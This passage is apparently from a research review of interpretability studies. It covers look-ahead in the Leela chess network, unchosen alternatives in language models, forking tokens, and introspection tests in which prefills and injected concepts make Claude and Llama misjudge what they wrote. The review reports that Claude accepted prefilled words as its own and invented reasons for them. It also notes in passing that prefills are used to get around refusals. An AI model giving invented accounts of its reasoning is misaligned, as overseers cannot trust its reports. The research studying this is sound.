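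Jenner and colleagues started with about 900,000 Lichess puzzles. Each has a single winning first move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. A turn by either player counts as one move, so the player who starts makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black must capture it with a pawn. The knight move makes sense only because White can then give checkmate by moving a rook to h4.

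Many puzzles don't require look-ahead, because a player can recognise a familiar pattern. The researchers therefore removed every puzzle in which a tiny Leela network with 390,000 parameters gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. Of the rest, they kept only those in which the full network gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles.

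The results therefore apply to difficult tactical boards, not to chess in general. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually capturing the piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects described below are weaker in the other 17 per cent of the selected puzzles.

### The square of the third move

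For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed pairs of boards that differ in a way that only look-ahead would detect. They made small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept a change that ruined the best move for the full network but hardly affected the tiny network's output. They then ran the full network on the original board, replacing the state of one square at one layer with that square's state from the changed board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

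The square where the boards differed had the largest effect in the early layers, and the target square of the first move had the largest effect in the late layers. Both results are unsurprising, because the difference between the boards enters at the first of these squares and the network computes the move's score at the second. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move became important. In the knight puzzle this is h4, where nothing happens until two moves later. Patching this square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the remaining squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

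This shows that the network depends on information stored at the third move's target square, but that information might not be about the third move. A pattern-matching network might mark h4 as a promising square for a rook without computing what follows the knight move. Jenner and colleagues therefore traced where the information goes and what it contains.

### The attention heads

When the researchers patched one attention head at a time, head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than any other. Each head has 4,096 attention weights, one for every pair of squares. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was the one that lets the first move's target square read from the third move's target square. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting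 the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

In the knight puzzle, this weight would carry information from h4 to g6, where the network computes the score of the knight move. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. The result doesn't hold for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the first move. The other 4,095 weights together mattered more than this one in those puzzles, so L12H12 may have a different function there.

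Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could identify the squares it would attack from there.

To test this, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the attention heads for the piece that would move there. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. This lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is stronger evidence of look-ahead than the patching result, because a network that simply marked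 h4 as a good square would depend less on information about what a rook could attack from there.

### The probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square. They gave it the first move's target square t, then had it score every square y on the board:

score(y) = [U h(y, l)] · [V h(t, l)],

where h(y, l) is the state of square y after layer l, and U and V are matrices learned in training. The probe chooses the square with the highest score. L12H12 computes its attention weights in the same way, which is why the researchers chose this form.

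The probe's accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe could not have worked out the move from the board on its own. A companion probe predicted which square the piece would come from. The high accuracy depends on the choice of puzzles. The researchers kept only those with one clear line that Leela can find, and boards with several good continuations would have no single third move to predict.

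The experiments show that Leela represents a later move and that this representation helps cause an earlier move. This resembles backward planning in language models, but the experiments don't test forward planning. When the third move is due, Leela receives a new board and computes its choice from scratch, so the earlier representation can't cause the network to play that move.

Jenner and colleagues don't describe the exact algorithm, and they leave several findings unexplained. For example, patching the target square of the opponent's reply had little effect. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that losing track of the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) aims to trace a chess network's computation from end to end.

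### How far ahead and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's fourth, six turns after the current one. In the longest puzzles, probe accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was only slightly higher than on a network with random weights. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect. The seventh move therefore seems near the limit of what the network can represent in one pass.

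The effects also depended on the kind of puzzle. They were strongest for later moves that came after two moves to the same square, as in a sacrifice and capture, and went to a different square. This held for the third and fifth moves, and to some extent for the seventh. L12H12 showed a similar pattern with some exceptions, and in certain puzzles it carried information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's. Cruz concludes that the network reuses the same mechanism at different distances. L12H12 mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer, L12H17, mattered more when it did not.

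Probes could also read the opponent's replies with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square can't reveal, or it may not use it to choose the move at all.

Jenner and colleagues had examined only the best line, so they could not say whether Leela represents several lines and compares them. To find out, Cruz looked for puzzles in which the network assigned each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and each move had an almost forced continuation. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

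When Cruz patched the target square of the first move in either of the two lines, A or B, the network became more likely to choose the other line. Patching the target square of B's third move often had the same effect as patching that of its first move. In puzzles where attention head L12H12 was active, it carried information from the third move to the first separately within each line.

This is good evidence that the network represents two lines at once and that each line's later move supports its own first move, but weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all moves have to add up to one, so anything that makes B less attractive makes A more likely, even if no part of the network compares the lines. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz analysed.

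### Solutions that the output drops

In Cruz's test, the rejected line was almost as likely as the chosen one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied a more surprising case, in which the network favours a winning move in its middle layers but drops it in later ones.

They adapted the logit lens to Leela. To see which move the network favoured after a given layer, they switched off the attention and MLPs in all higher layers and used the output step to turn the resulting states into move probabilities. They called a puzzle forgotten if the correct first move ranked highest after some layer but not in the output. Using selection criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. In all the forgotten puzzles, the network favoured the correct later moves when given the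 boards that followed the correct first move.

In one of them, capturing on f1 with the queen leads to checkmate on the player's next move. The table shows the probabilities of this capture and of the queen retreat to c8, which the network finally preferred.

| After layer | Queen captures on f1 | Queen retreats to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.01% |
| 11 | 60% | 0.06% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.07% |
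| 13 | 31% | 2.4% |
| 14 (output) | 6% | 37% |

A separate part of the network, which estimates who will win, gave the player a 1.4 per cent chance of winning on the original board but 99.8 per cent on the board after the capture. The network could therefore identify the winning board when given that board as input, but it did not choose the move that led there.

In the first row of the table, the network already favoured the winning capture after layer 0, when it had hardly had an opportunity to look ahead. Four different queen captures shared 98 per cent of the probability, so the network was probably just favouring captures. The early layers may also rank the solutions to the forgotten puzzles highly just because most of them are captures or checks. Stopping the network after layer 12 would also make it a much weaker player, with a rating of 1356 on the standard Elo measure of chess strength,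 compared with 2268 for the full network. A middle layer may therefore favour the correct move without having calculated why it wins.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching again had a large effect at the third move's target square, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the example above, setting the one relevant weight in L12H12 to zero reduced the capture's final probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead thus still contributed to a move that the network did not choose.

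They also estimated how often the middle layers depended on look-ahead to rank the solution first. They used 2,068 forgotten puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked highest after layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 per cent of them, and cutting a similar weight in another head as well raised this to 44.4 per cent. When they instead cut the most strongly attended other connection in each head, the figure was 7.5 per cent. These estimates of look-ahead's effect are lower limits, because the information can take other routes. In a substantial share of these puzzles, look-ahead had put the solution in first place before the final layer ranked it lower.

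### Why the network drops them

In 63.4 per cent of all forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked highest after the attention part of the final layer, so only the last MLP could have displaced it.

The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles. In 68.3 per cent, the network instead played a quiet move, which neither captures nor gives check. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers apply a general preference for safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these puzzles. They measured this preference using evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, an older chess engine, including king safety and threats. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

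They then steered the network after layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

This supports the idea that caution displaces the solution, but it doesn't show that steering only recovered answers the network had already found. With the same steering, the network solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4 per cent of those whose solution had not ranked highest at any layer. Sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a less cautious network will solve more puzzles even without a stored solution. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles suggests that the earlier computation helped,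 although these puzzles may also have been closer to being solved.

Training on these boards would not have produced the network's preference for safety. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data, the search ranked the correct move first in 99.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles. The network had probably learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to unusual boards.

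Researchers can follow a specific option through Leela's layers, show that look-ahead supports it, and locate much of its rejection in the final MLP. They still don't know how that MLP implements the preference for safety. In the rhyme experiments, researchers found no step at which Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected "habit".

### Differences from language models

Jenner and colleagues present their result as proof that a network can learn look-ahead without being designed to, but caution against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from it. One reason is that all of Leela's squares can attend to one another, whereas attention in language models is causal. The third move's square can therefore send information to the first move's square wherever the two are on the board. "Backward in time" refers to the order of moves in an imagined line of play, not to the order of tokens. The third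 move isn't part of the input when Leela chooses the first, and Leela can store information about it at h4 only because the board always has 64 squares. A language model has no position yet for a word it hasn't written, so it must store any information about that word at existing positions.

Leela also has nothing like the KV cache. It discards all its hidden states after choosing a move, and the next pass starts from a new board. The original network also receives the seven preceding boards, but these record the game, not the network's computations. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to work without them. If Leela favoured a sacrifice and then rejected it, later passes would have no access to that information.

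Leela produces no text, so no later step has to explain the move. The experiments can therefore show which alternatives influenced a choice, but not whether a model could report them.

The restriction on layers does apply to Leela. The first move's square reads the third move's square in layer 12, which leaves two layers to use the result. If a language model rejected an option in its last MLP, as Leela often does, later positions could still read the lower layers that had favoured the option, but not the state in which the model rejected it.

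### Chess models that read games move by move

Some chess transformers are much closer to language models than Leela is, because they read a game as a sequence of moves and predict the next one. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) reports that such models, given enough training data, learn to track the pieces and predict legal moves. Later work, summarised in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), found that simple probes can read the pieces' locations from the hidden states, and that the models also estimate the players' strength. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) tests how accurately models can reconstruct the board from the moves.

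All of this concerns the current board and the players, not future moves. No published study appears to have tested whether a chess transformer that reads games move by move looks ahead the way Leela does.

Such a test would be more relevant to language models than the work on Leela, because these models keep their earlier states as the game continues. Suppose a model sacrifices a knight and its states at that point encode a later rook move. Researchers could replace those states with ones that encode a different follow-up, without changing the written moves, and see whether the model's next move changes. If it did, the model would be reading its earlier plan from the cache instead of working out the best move again from the game so far.

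## Paths and answers the model did not choose

Every chess move has a definite name, so researchers could follow the winning moves that Leela favoured and then dropped. What counts as an alternative is less clear in text, and the claim that a model "encodes an alternative" can mean at least three things. Suppose again that a model continues "Bread and" with "butter".

- A named alternative is a specific option that a hidden state represents, such as "cheese" here, or "habit" beside "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.
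- A spread of outcomes is a set of probabilities for where the whole text will end up, for example how often a story that begins this way would turn out to be about a bakery.
- The output probabilities are the model's probabilities for the next token only, such as 60 per cent for "butter" and 30 for "cheese".

A model computes output probabilities at every position by design, but only experiments can establish whether its hidden states also contain named alternatives or a spread of outcomes.

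### Two correct routes through a graph

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for a named alternative in a task that always has two right answers. They trained small transformers, with the 12-layer design of GPT-3 Small, to find a route through a graph from node 1 to node 2. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order. In a simplified example from the paper, the prompt is

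1 9, 7 2, 9 5, 1 3, 3 7, 5 2:

and the model may answer either 1 9 5 2 or 1 3 7 2. If it writes the first, the second is the unchosen alternative.

The real graphs also contain decoys, which start at node 1 and are as long as the correct routes but end somewhere other than node 2. In the short version of the task, each correct route has two nodes between start and goal, and there are two decoys. In the long version, each route has four intermediate nodes, and there is one decoy. Apart from the start and the goal, the routes have no nodes in common. The graphs also have side branches and randomly assigned node numbers, so a model can find a route only by working through the edges.

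The prompt also lists the decoys' edges, so the hidden states will contain some information about the decoys. The researchers therefore tested whether the states contain more information about the unused correct route than about a decoy.

### Compressing the states into codes

On short graphs, the states at all prompt positions in layers 1 to 11 amount to about 590,000 numbers per prompt, far too many to estimate directly what they have in common with a route. The researchers therefore compressed them with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder. An encoder network turns all the states for one prompt into a single vector and replaces it with the closest of 256 vectors in a learned codebook. A decoder then approximates the original states from that codebook entry. The compression discards most of the detail, and on short graphs the average error of the rebuilt states was 75 per cent of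 the size of the originals.

The researchers also assigned codes to the routes, and measured how closely the two sets of codes were related. If Z_H is the code of the prompt's states and Z_P the code of a route, their mutual information is

I(Z_H; Z_P) = Σ p(z_h, z_p) log [ p(z_h, z_p) / ( p(z_h) p(z_p) ) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of codes and p stands for how often a code or a pair occurs in the dataset. If the two codes are unrelated, each pair occurs as often as chance predicts, every logarithm is zero, and so is the sum. If there were only two equally common codes on each side and they always matched, the mutual information would be log 2, or one bit.

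A choice among 256 codes carries at most 8 bits. Two intermediate nodes drawn from 26 possible numbers already require more than 9, so the code can't spell out even one route in full. The absolute values therefore mean little, and the researchers relied on a ratio:

I(Z_H; Z_alternative) / I(Z_H; Z_decoy).

The ratio covers only graphs that the model solved. A ratio above 1 means that the code contains more information about the unused correct route than about a decoy. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes ranked the cases in the right order, which supports using them for comparisons.

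| Training | Ratio, short graphs | Accuracy, short graphs | Ratio, long graphs | Accuracy, long graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| To predict the next two tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the models keep information about the unused route, and that they keep less of it when routes are longer. The second conclusion is doubtful because the ratios for short and long graphs are not on the same scale. The researchers gave each route a single code for short graphs, but for long graphs they calculated the mutual information for each node and averaged it. They also used only every third layer for long graphs, and the number of decoys differed.

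A ratio above 1 also doesn't require the model to have found the whole alternative route. The researchers never attached side branches to the goal, so in the example the goal (node 2) has exactly two neighbours, nodes 5 and 7, one on each correct route. A model that searches backwards from the goal would represent both neighbours before connecting either to the start. That alone would give it more information about the unused route than about a decoy, which never touches the goal.

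### How far ahead the prompt's states reach

The same study measured how much information the prompt's states contain about each later step of the answer by comparing the code for those states with a code for the top-layer state used to generate each token. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can follow, the mutual information between the two codes had fallen to about a fifth of its initial value at ten tokens ahead.

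It did not fall in this way on the graphs. In the short task, the prompt's states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, even though the model writes the first one earlier. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal. This fits the structure of the graphs, since the second intermediate node must be one of the goal's two neighbours, while several edges lead away from the start. Training on two tokens at a time made no consistent difference.

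These results don't show that the model has chosen a route before it starts to write. States that represented "5 or 7" would be informative about the second intermediate node even if the model had not yet chosen between them. The first node it writes could then determine the choice, because 9 leads to 5 and 3 leads to 7.

### Readable states with no known reader

The code covers layers 1 to 11 of a 12-layer model, which are the layers that later positions can read (1 to L − 1), so anything it captured about the unused route was in readable states. But because a single code covers all of these layers and every position in the prompt, we can't tell from it whether the information was at the token for node 7 or at the final colon, or whether it was in layer 2 or layer 11. If it was only in layer 11, later positions could use it only in their own last layer. The study's layer-by-layer measurements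 concern the next token in ordinary text, not unused routes.

The researchers did not change any states to see whether the model uses this information. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes a related network, a small transformer that finds paths through trees. It assembles pieces of the path at several earlier positions, and the final position copies them when it can't complete a long path by itself. The study tested this by replacing the states at those earlier positions. However, the copied pieces belong to the answer the model is about to give. A model that has already written 1 9 does not need to look up 1 3 7 2, and neither study tested whether it could.

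### Ruling out inference by elimination

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave Gemma-4-31B, a much larger general-purpose model, prompts describing a graph with two branches that led to different rewards. Gemma had to answer A or B, and Sion tried to read the unchosen branch from the hidden state just before the answer.

The first probe's task was to identify the node two steps along the unchosen branch from six candidates. It was right for both graphs in a related pair 2.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.8 per cent for guessing and 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used simple features of the text and Gemma's choice. But the probe also failed to identify nodes on the chosen branch that the prompt linked directly to Gemma's choice, so its failure on the unchosen branch is weak evidence about what Gemma represents.

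A better probe compared the state before the answer with the states at the node names in the prompt. On development data, it was right for both graphs in 69 per cent of pairs. However, only two nodes were two steps from the start, one on each branch, and a control that identified the chosen node and output the other scored 82 per cent. The probe could therefore have succeeded without any information specific to the unchosen branch.

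To prevent the probe from succeeding by elimination, Sion built pairs of graphs that had the same node names and the same best choice but differed in which continuation of the unchosen branch led to the reward. The states at the two candidate names were identical within each pair, so the probe could detect the difference only from the state before the answer. It was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A control probe for the chosen branch was right 75.6 per cent of the time, but under less strict conditions.

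Accuracy for the unchosen branch rose to 70.3 per cent when the rules that differed came before the node names, so that the states at the names could differ too. A probe given only the states at the names did no better than chance, so the successful probe must have combined them with the state before the answer. This suggests that probing one position can miss information spread over several. Sion treats these last results as exploratory and does not conclude that Gemma lacks a representation of the other path.

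The path-finding study is less exposed to the elimination problem because its measure received no list of candidates. But it used small models trained on one task, so its ratios aren't evidence that a general-purpose model keeps its unused options in the same way.

### Forking tokens

Nobody can list the alternatives in ordinary text in advance, but researchers can have a model continue from the same point many times and see how each continuation ends. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to look for forking tokens. A token is a forking token if replacing it with another likely token would have led to a very different outcome.

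They first had GPT-3.5 answer a question with step-by-step reasoning, always taking the most likely token. They then went back to each position in that answer and listed the tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent. For each of these tokens, they sampled 30 continuations, and a second model extracted the final answer from each one. The probability of ending with answer a, measured at position t, is

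o_t(a) = Σ_w p(w | x_<t) · q(a | x_<t, w),

where x_<t is the text before position t, p is the model's probability for token w, and q is the probability-weighted share of the continuations after w that end in a. The values of o_t for all answers make up the outcome distribution. A sudden change in this distribution from one position to the next indicates a forking token.

In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Up to the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. GPT-3.5 then wrote "Mia", and almost every continuation from there ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" completely changed the outcomes.

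Some forks occurred at less obvious places. In one arithmetic problem, GPT-3.5's final answer depended on whether it opened a parenthesis or wrote "by". Forks were also more common in some tasks than in others. The researchers found at least one sudden change in 63 per cent of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43 per cent of answers to general-knowledge questions, and in none of the answers about coin flips.

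With only 30 continuations per token, some of the smaller fluctuations were sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) collected hundreds of continuations per token from two 8-billion-parameter models. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but the sharp changes at forking points remained.

When the answer depends on which token the model samples at a fork, such as "Mia" or "Robin", the hidden states before that token did not determine the answer. The 2024 study suggests that models may often decide on an answer as they write instead of planning it. Resampling shows what a model could have written from a given point, but not whether its hidden states represented those possibilities at the time.

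### Predicting the spread of outcomes

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states contain the outcome distribution. They had Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, an open model with 28 layers, answer ten algebra problems, and calculated the outcome distribution at each position in its answers. They then trained linear probes to predict each position's distribution from the hidden state at that position.

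The text so far already contains a lot of information about the likely answer. To test whether Llama's states add anything beyond the text, the researchers also trained probes on the states of a different model, Gemma-2 2B Instruct, run on the same text. They measured the error as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the predicted distribution moves away from the true one.

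At layer 8, the error was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer with certainty gave an error of 0.85. Both models' probes worked best at around layers 6 to 10. In higher layers, the error stayed low for Llama but rose for Gemma. Llama's states therefore seem to contain some information about its own likely answers that another model can't get from the text. Later positions could read this information at layer 8 of 28, which would leave them most of their layers to use it.

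However, the difference between the two models is modest evidence. The researchers tested the probes on positions held back from training, but these came from the same ten problems as the training positions. Since the outcome distribution changes little between forks, a probe can do well just by recognising which part of an answer a state comes from. Llama's states are also longer vectors than Gemma's, which gives a linear probe more dimensions to use.

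### Where steering can still change the answer

Zur and colleagues also tested when steering could redirect Llama to another answer. They took 500 responses that ended in the desired answer and 500 that ended in a different one, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. In their main example, the difference vector that best separated the two groups came from layer 12, near the end of the response. They added this vector at one position and every token generated after it, and measured how much more often Llama gave the desired answer than without steering.

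The problem asked for the profit or loss on a book sold at 25.75, given that selling it at 27.50 makes a 10 per cent profit. The correct answer is a 3 per cent profit, but Llama answered a 3 per cent loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the 114th token, where Llama wrote that it would now calculate the "loss". The outcome distribution shifted sharply towards the wrong answer at that token, and steering almost never worked from then on.

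Across positions in this example, steering worked better where the desired answer was more likely without it (a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales). The average correlation over four examples was 0.64. The researchers chose these examples because Llama was unsure of the answer, so the results may not apply to questions on which it is confident.

Successful steering before the fork shows that Llama could still reach the other answer, but not that the state at that position contained it. The vector came from late positions, where the final answer had probably appeared in the text, so steering may have added information that the state lacked. The researchers also added the vector at every later token, so the result does not depend on one earlier state. After the fork, steering has to overcome the written word "loss", which every later position can read.

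### Uncertain wording and uncertain answers

The second most likely token in a model's output probabilities can begin a different answer. In a physics question from the 2024 study, GPT-3.5 gave the token "9" a probability of 54 per cent and "8" a probability of 29 per cent, and these tokens began the answers 9.8 and 8.9 metres per second squared. In other cases, the second most likely token may only begin another wording of the same answer.

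*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives an example in which a model's next words were still uncertain but its final answer no longer was. The researchers examined how OLMo-3.1-32B-Think solved a competition mathematics problem, sampling 16 continuations at each line break to estimate how likely it was to succeed from there. Of the ten steps with the least predictable wording, six fell in a part of the solution where the sampled continuations always reached the correct answer.

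The researchers located the turning points more accurately by interrupting OLMo at each line break, asking for its final answer, and selecting the ten steps at which that answer changed most. These steps accounted for 3.6 times as much of the change in OLMo's chance of success.

Later positions can't read the output probabilities from which an earlier token was drawn. The spread of outcomes is easier to recover, because in Llama a probe could predict it from layers that later positions can read. If a model used the hidden states in those layers to answer a question about its reasoning, it could correctly report that another answer had been likely, even if it had never worked out the steps to that answer.

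## Asking a model whether it meant what it said: tests on Claude and Llama

The simplest way to test whether a model can access an earlier intention is to ask it whether it meant what it said. A correct answer is weak evidence, because the model could infer it from the text alone. Researchers have therefore altered a model's earlier hidden states without changing the text, then checked whether its answer changed.

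Two of these experiments use a prefill, text that someone else places at the start of a model's reply as if the model had written it. People often use prefills to get around a model's refusals, so a model benefits from being able to tell a prefill from its own words.

### A prefilled word and an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test, first published online in 2025, on Claude models. The user shows Claude a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey prefills the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

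Claude could arrive at this answer by rereading the sentence and estimating how likely it would have been to say "bread", or by checking the earlier states in which it had already computed what to say. Lindsey points out that there is a range of possibilities in between, because a later position can attend to anything from the words alone to a nearly finished prediction.

To find out which earlier states matter, Lindsey injected the concept of the prefilled word into the hidden states at the tokens of the sentence. This is a form of steering. The direction for a word w was

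v(w) = h(w) − (average of h over 100 other words),

where h(w) is Claude's hidden state at the end of the prompt "Tell me about w", just before it replies. The text of the conversation stayed the same.

Lindsey ran the test on 50 random sentence-word pairs, at five injection strengths and at layers across the network. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply disowned the word. When the matching concept was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and said more often that it had meant to say it. Lindsey plots the drop across layers and strengths rather than giving a single rate. The drop was significant only within a certain range of layers, and was largest slightly past the middle of the network.

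Three controls narrow down the explanation:

- Injecting a random other concept at the same tokens shows how much any disturbance would change the answer. In Opus 4.1, the matching concept reduced disavowals by more than this.
- Injecting the matching concept only at the tokens of the follow-up question, after the prefilled word, did not have a similar effect. Claude therefore doesn't accept "bread" just because something has made bread prominent at the moment of answering.
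- Lindsey also asked Claude to copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not overwritten it. In a related experiment with the same sentences and concepts, Opus 4.1 could do this at moderate strengths while also naming the injected concept.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest drops of the nine released models Lindsey tested, and many of the others showed smaller drops. For each model, Lindsey reports the largest drop at any combination of layer and strength. With only 50 pairs, the best of many combinations will tend to show some drop by chance, so the small effects in the other models are uncertain. The models also differ in too many ways for us to tell whether greater capability explains the ranking.

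### Which states the answer depended on

Under the reading rule, an injection at a middle layer leaves all lower layers unchanged at every position. If Claude had judged the word using only the sentence's lower-layer states, the injection would not have changed its answer. The answer must therefore have depended on states above the layer of the injection, either at the sentence or at the positions that follow it.

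One of those positions is just before the prefilled word, where Claude computes what it would say. Injecting bread into the sentence may have made "bread" a likely prediction there. Claude would then have been right to say that "bread" fitted what it was about to write, even though it did not write the word. Lindsey did not distinguish this possibility from Claude reading the altered sentence directly.

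Lindsey suggests a mechanism based on "concordance heads", attention heads that Kamath and colleagues described. The query would represent the word in the reply, the key would represent the word that the earlier states predicted, and a close match would count as evidence that Claude had meant the word. The experiment did not test this mechanism.

In Lindsey's other experiments, Claude had to notice an injected concept or name it. Opus 4.1 did this best when the concept was injected about two-thirds of the way through the network, but injecting at that depth did not work in the prefill test. Claude may therefore use one mechanism to check a word against its earlier states and another to report what those states contain.

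When Claude accepted a prefilled word, it also gave reasons for having chosen it. In one reply Lindsey describes, Claude confidently gave a plausible account of why the word had come to mind. In another, about "bread", the account was so strange that Claude backed away from it in the same reply. Both accounts were invented, because Lindsey had supplied the word and the injection had made it seem to fit. The injection changed whether Claude accepted the word as its own, but did not enable it to explain the word correctly.

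### How settled Llama's topic is before it answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, studied topics instead of single words, mainly in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They wrote pairs of prompts in eight domains: foods, sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions. Each pair has an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific prompt with the same number of tokens, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

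Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt from the instruction-tuned model and 50 from its base model. In every domain, the instruction-tuned model chose its most common topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics. They conclude that the instruction-tuned model commits to a topic before its first token.

The samples show that the topic is predictable, but that alone doesn't establish a plan, as in Hanna and Ameisen's counting example. Llama could name the same food nearly every time and still choose it only when it reaches the word.

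A second experiment gives better evidence of an early preference. Asvin G. and Lindsey took the first few words of Llama's answer to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and used them as a prefill after the open prompt. They then measured the entropy of Llama's predictions,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability of token w. Entropy is low when the model is confident about the next token and high when many tokens are plausible. From the sixth token to the 300th, the average entropy was higher in all eight domains than when the same words followed the specific prompt.

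The extra information in the specific prompt, which specifies what to write about, doesn't seem to explain this result. The base model had the same information and showed the opposite pattern, with lower entropy after the open prompt. The instruction-tuned model seems to have a preference that the prefill disrupts, but this doesn't establish where the model stores that preference or whether it could report it.

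### Swapping the cached states

To test explicit reports, the researchers told Llama there was a 50 per cent chance that someone else had written the beginning of its reply. Llama had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of a prefill, and end with the verdict "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

They then edited the KV cache by replacing the keys and values at the user's prompt tokens with those computed from the other prompt in the pair. They left the states at the answer's tokens unchanged. Both versions of the experiment started from an open prompt and swapped in states from the specific one.

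| Llama's answer | Verdict without the swap | Verdict with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Its own, on a topic it chose freely | "not prefilled" | "prefilled", in all eight domains |
| Begins with a prefill on the specific prompt's topic | "prefilled", with a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 in five domains | probability of "prefilled" below 0.01 in four domains and 0.16 in the fifth |

The second version covers only five domains (food, sport, element, art form and technology) because short prefills of 4 to 15 tokens reliably triggered detection only in these. The remaining probability of 0.16 was for the chemical element. In the first version, the researchers varied where the swap began. The false verdict appeared in all eight domains for at least one starting point, but in only five when the swap began at the first token of the answer. With one pair of prompts per domain, these counts show that the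 effect exists but are too small to establish how often it would occur.

The most informative result is that the swap still worked when the researchers made it after Llama had finished answering, just as it began to analyse its answer. By then Llama had computed all the answer's states from the original prompt. If it had already classified the opening as foreign while writing, and the verdict only repeated that classification, the late swap should not have mattered. Llama must instead have gone back to the user's tokens and compared them with the answer when it produced the verdict.

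The style of the answer can't have been the deciding factor in the cases where the swap reversed Llama's verdict, because the swap didn't change a word of the answer. Llama's written analysis cites style instead. In a published example with a real prefill and no swap, it called the opening "a bit more poetic than my usual tone". The instructions had told it to look for changes in style.

### The test of the surprise directions

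Llama might also detect a prefill because its tokens were improbable. The surprise of a token w is −log p(w), where p(w) is the probability the model gave it at the previous position. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's hidden states that track surprise, and steering along them changed the entropy of its predictions. Surprise therefore affects how confidently Llama continues a text, and it might also produce the verdict.

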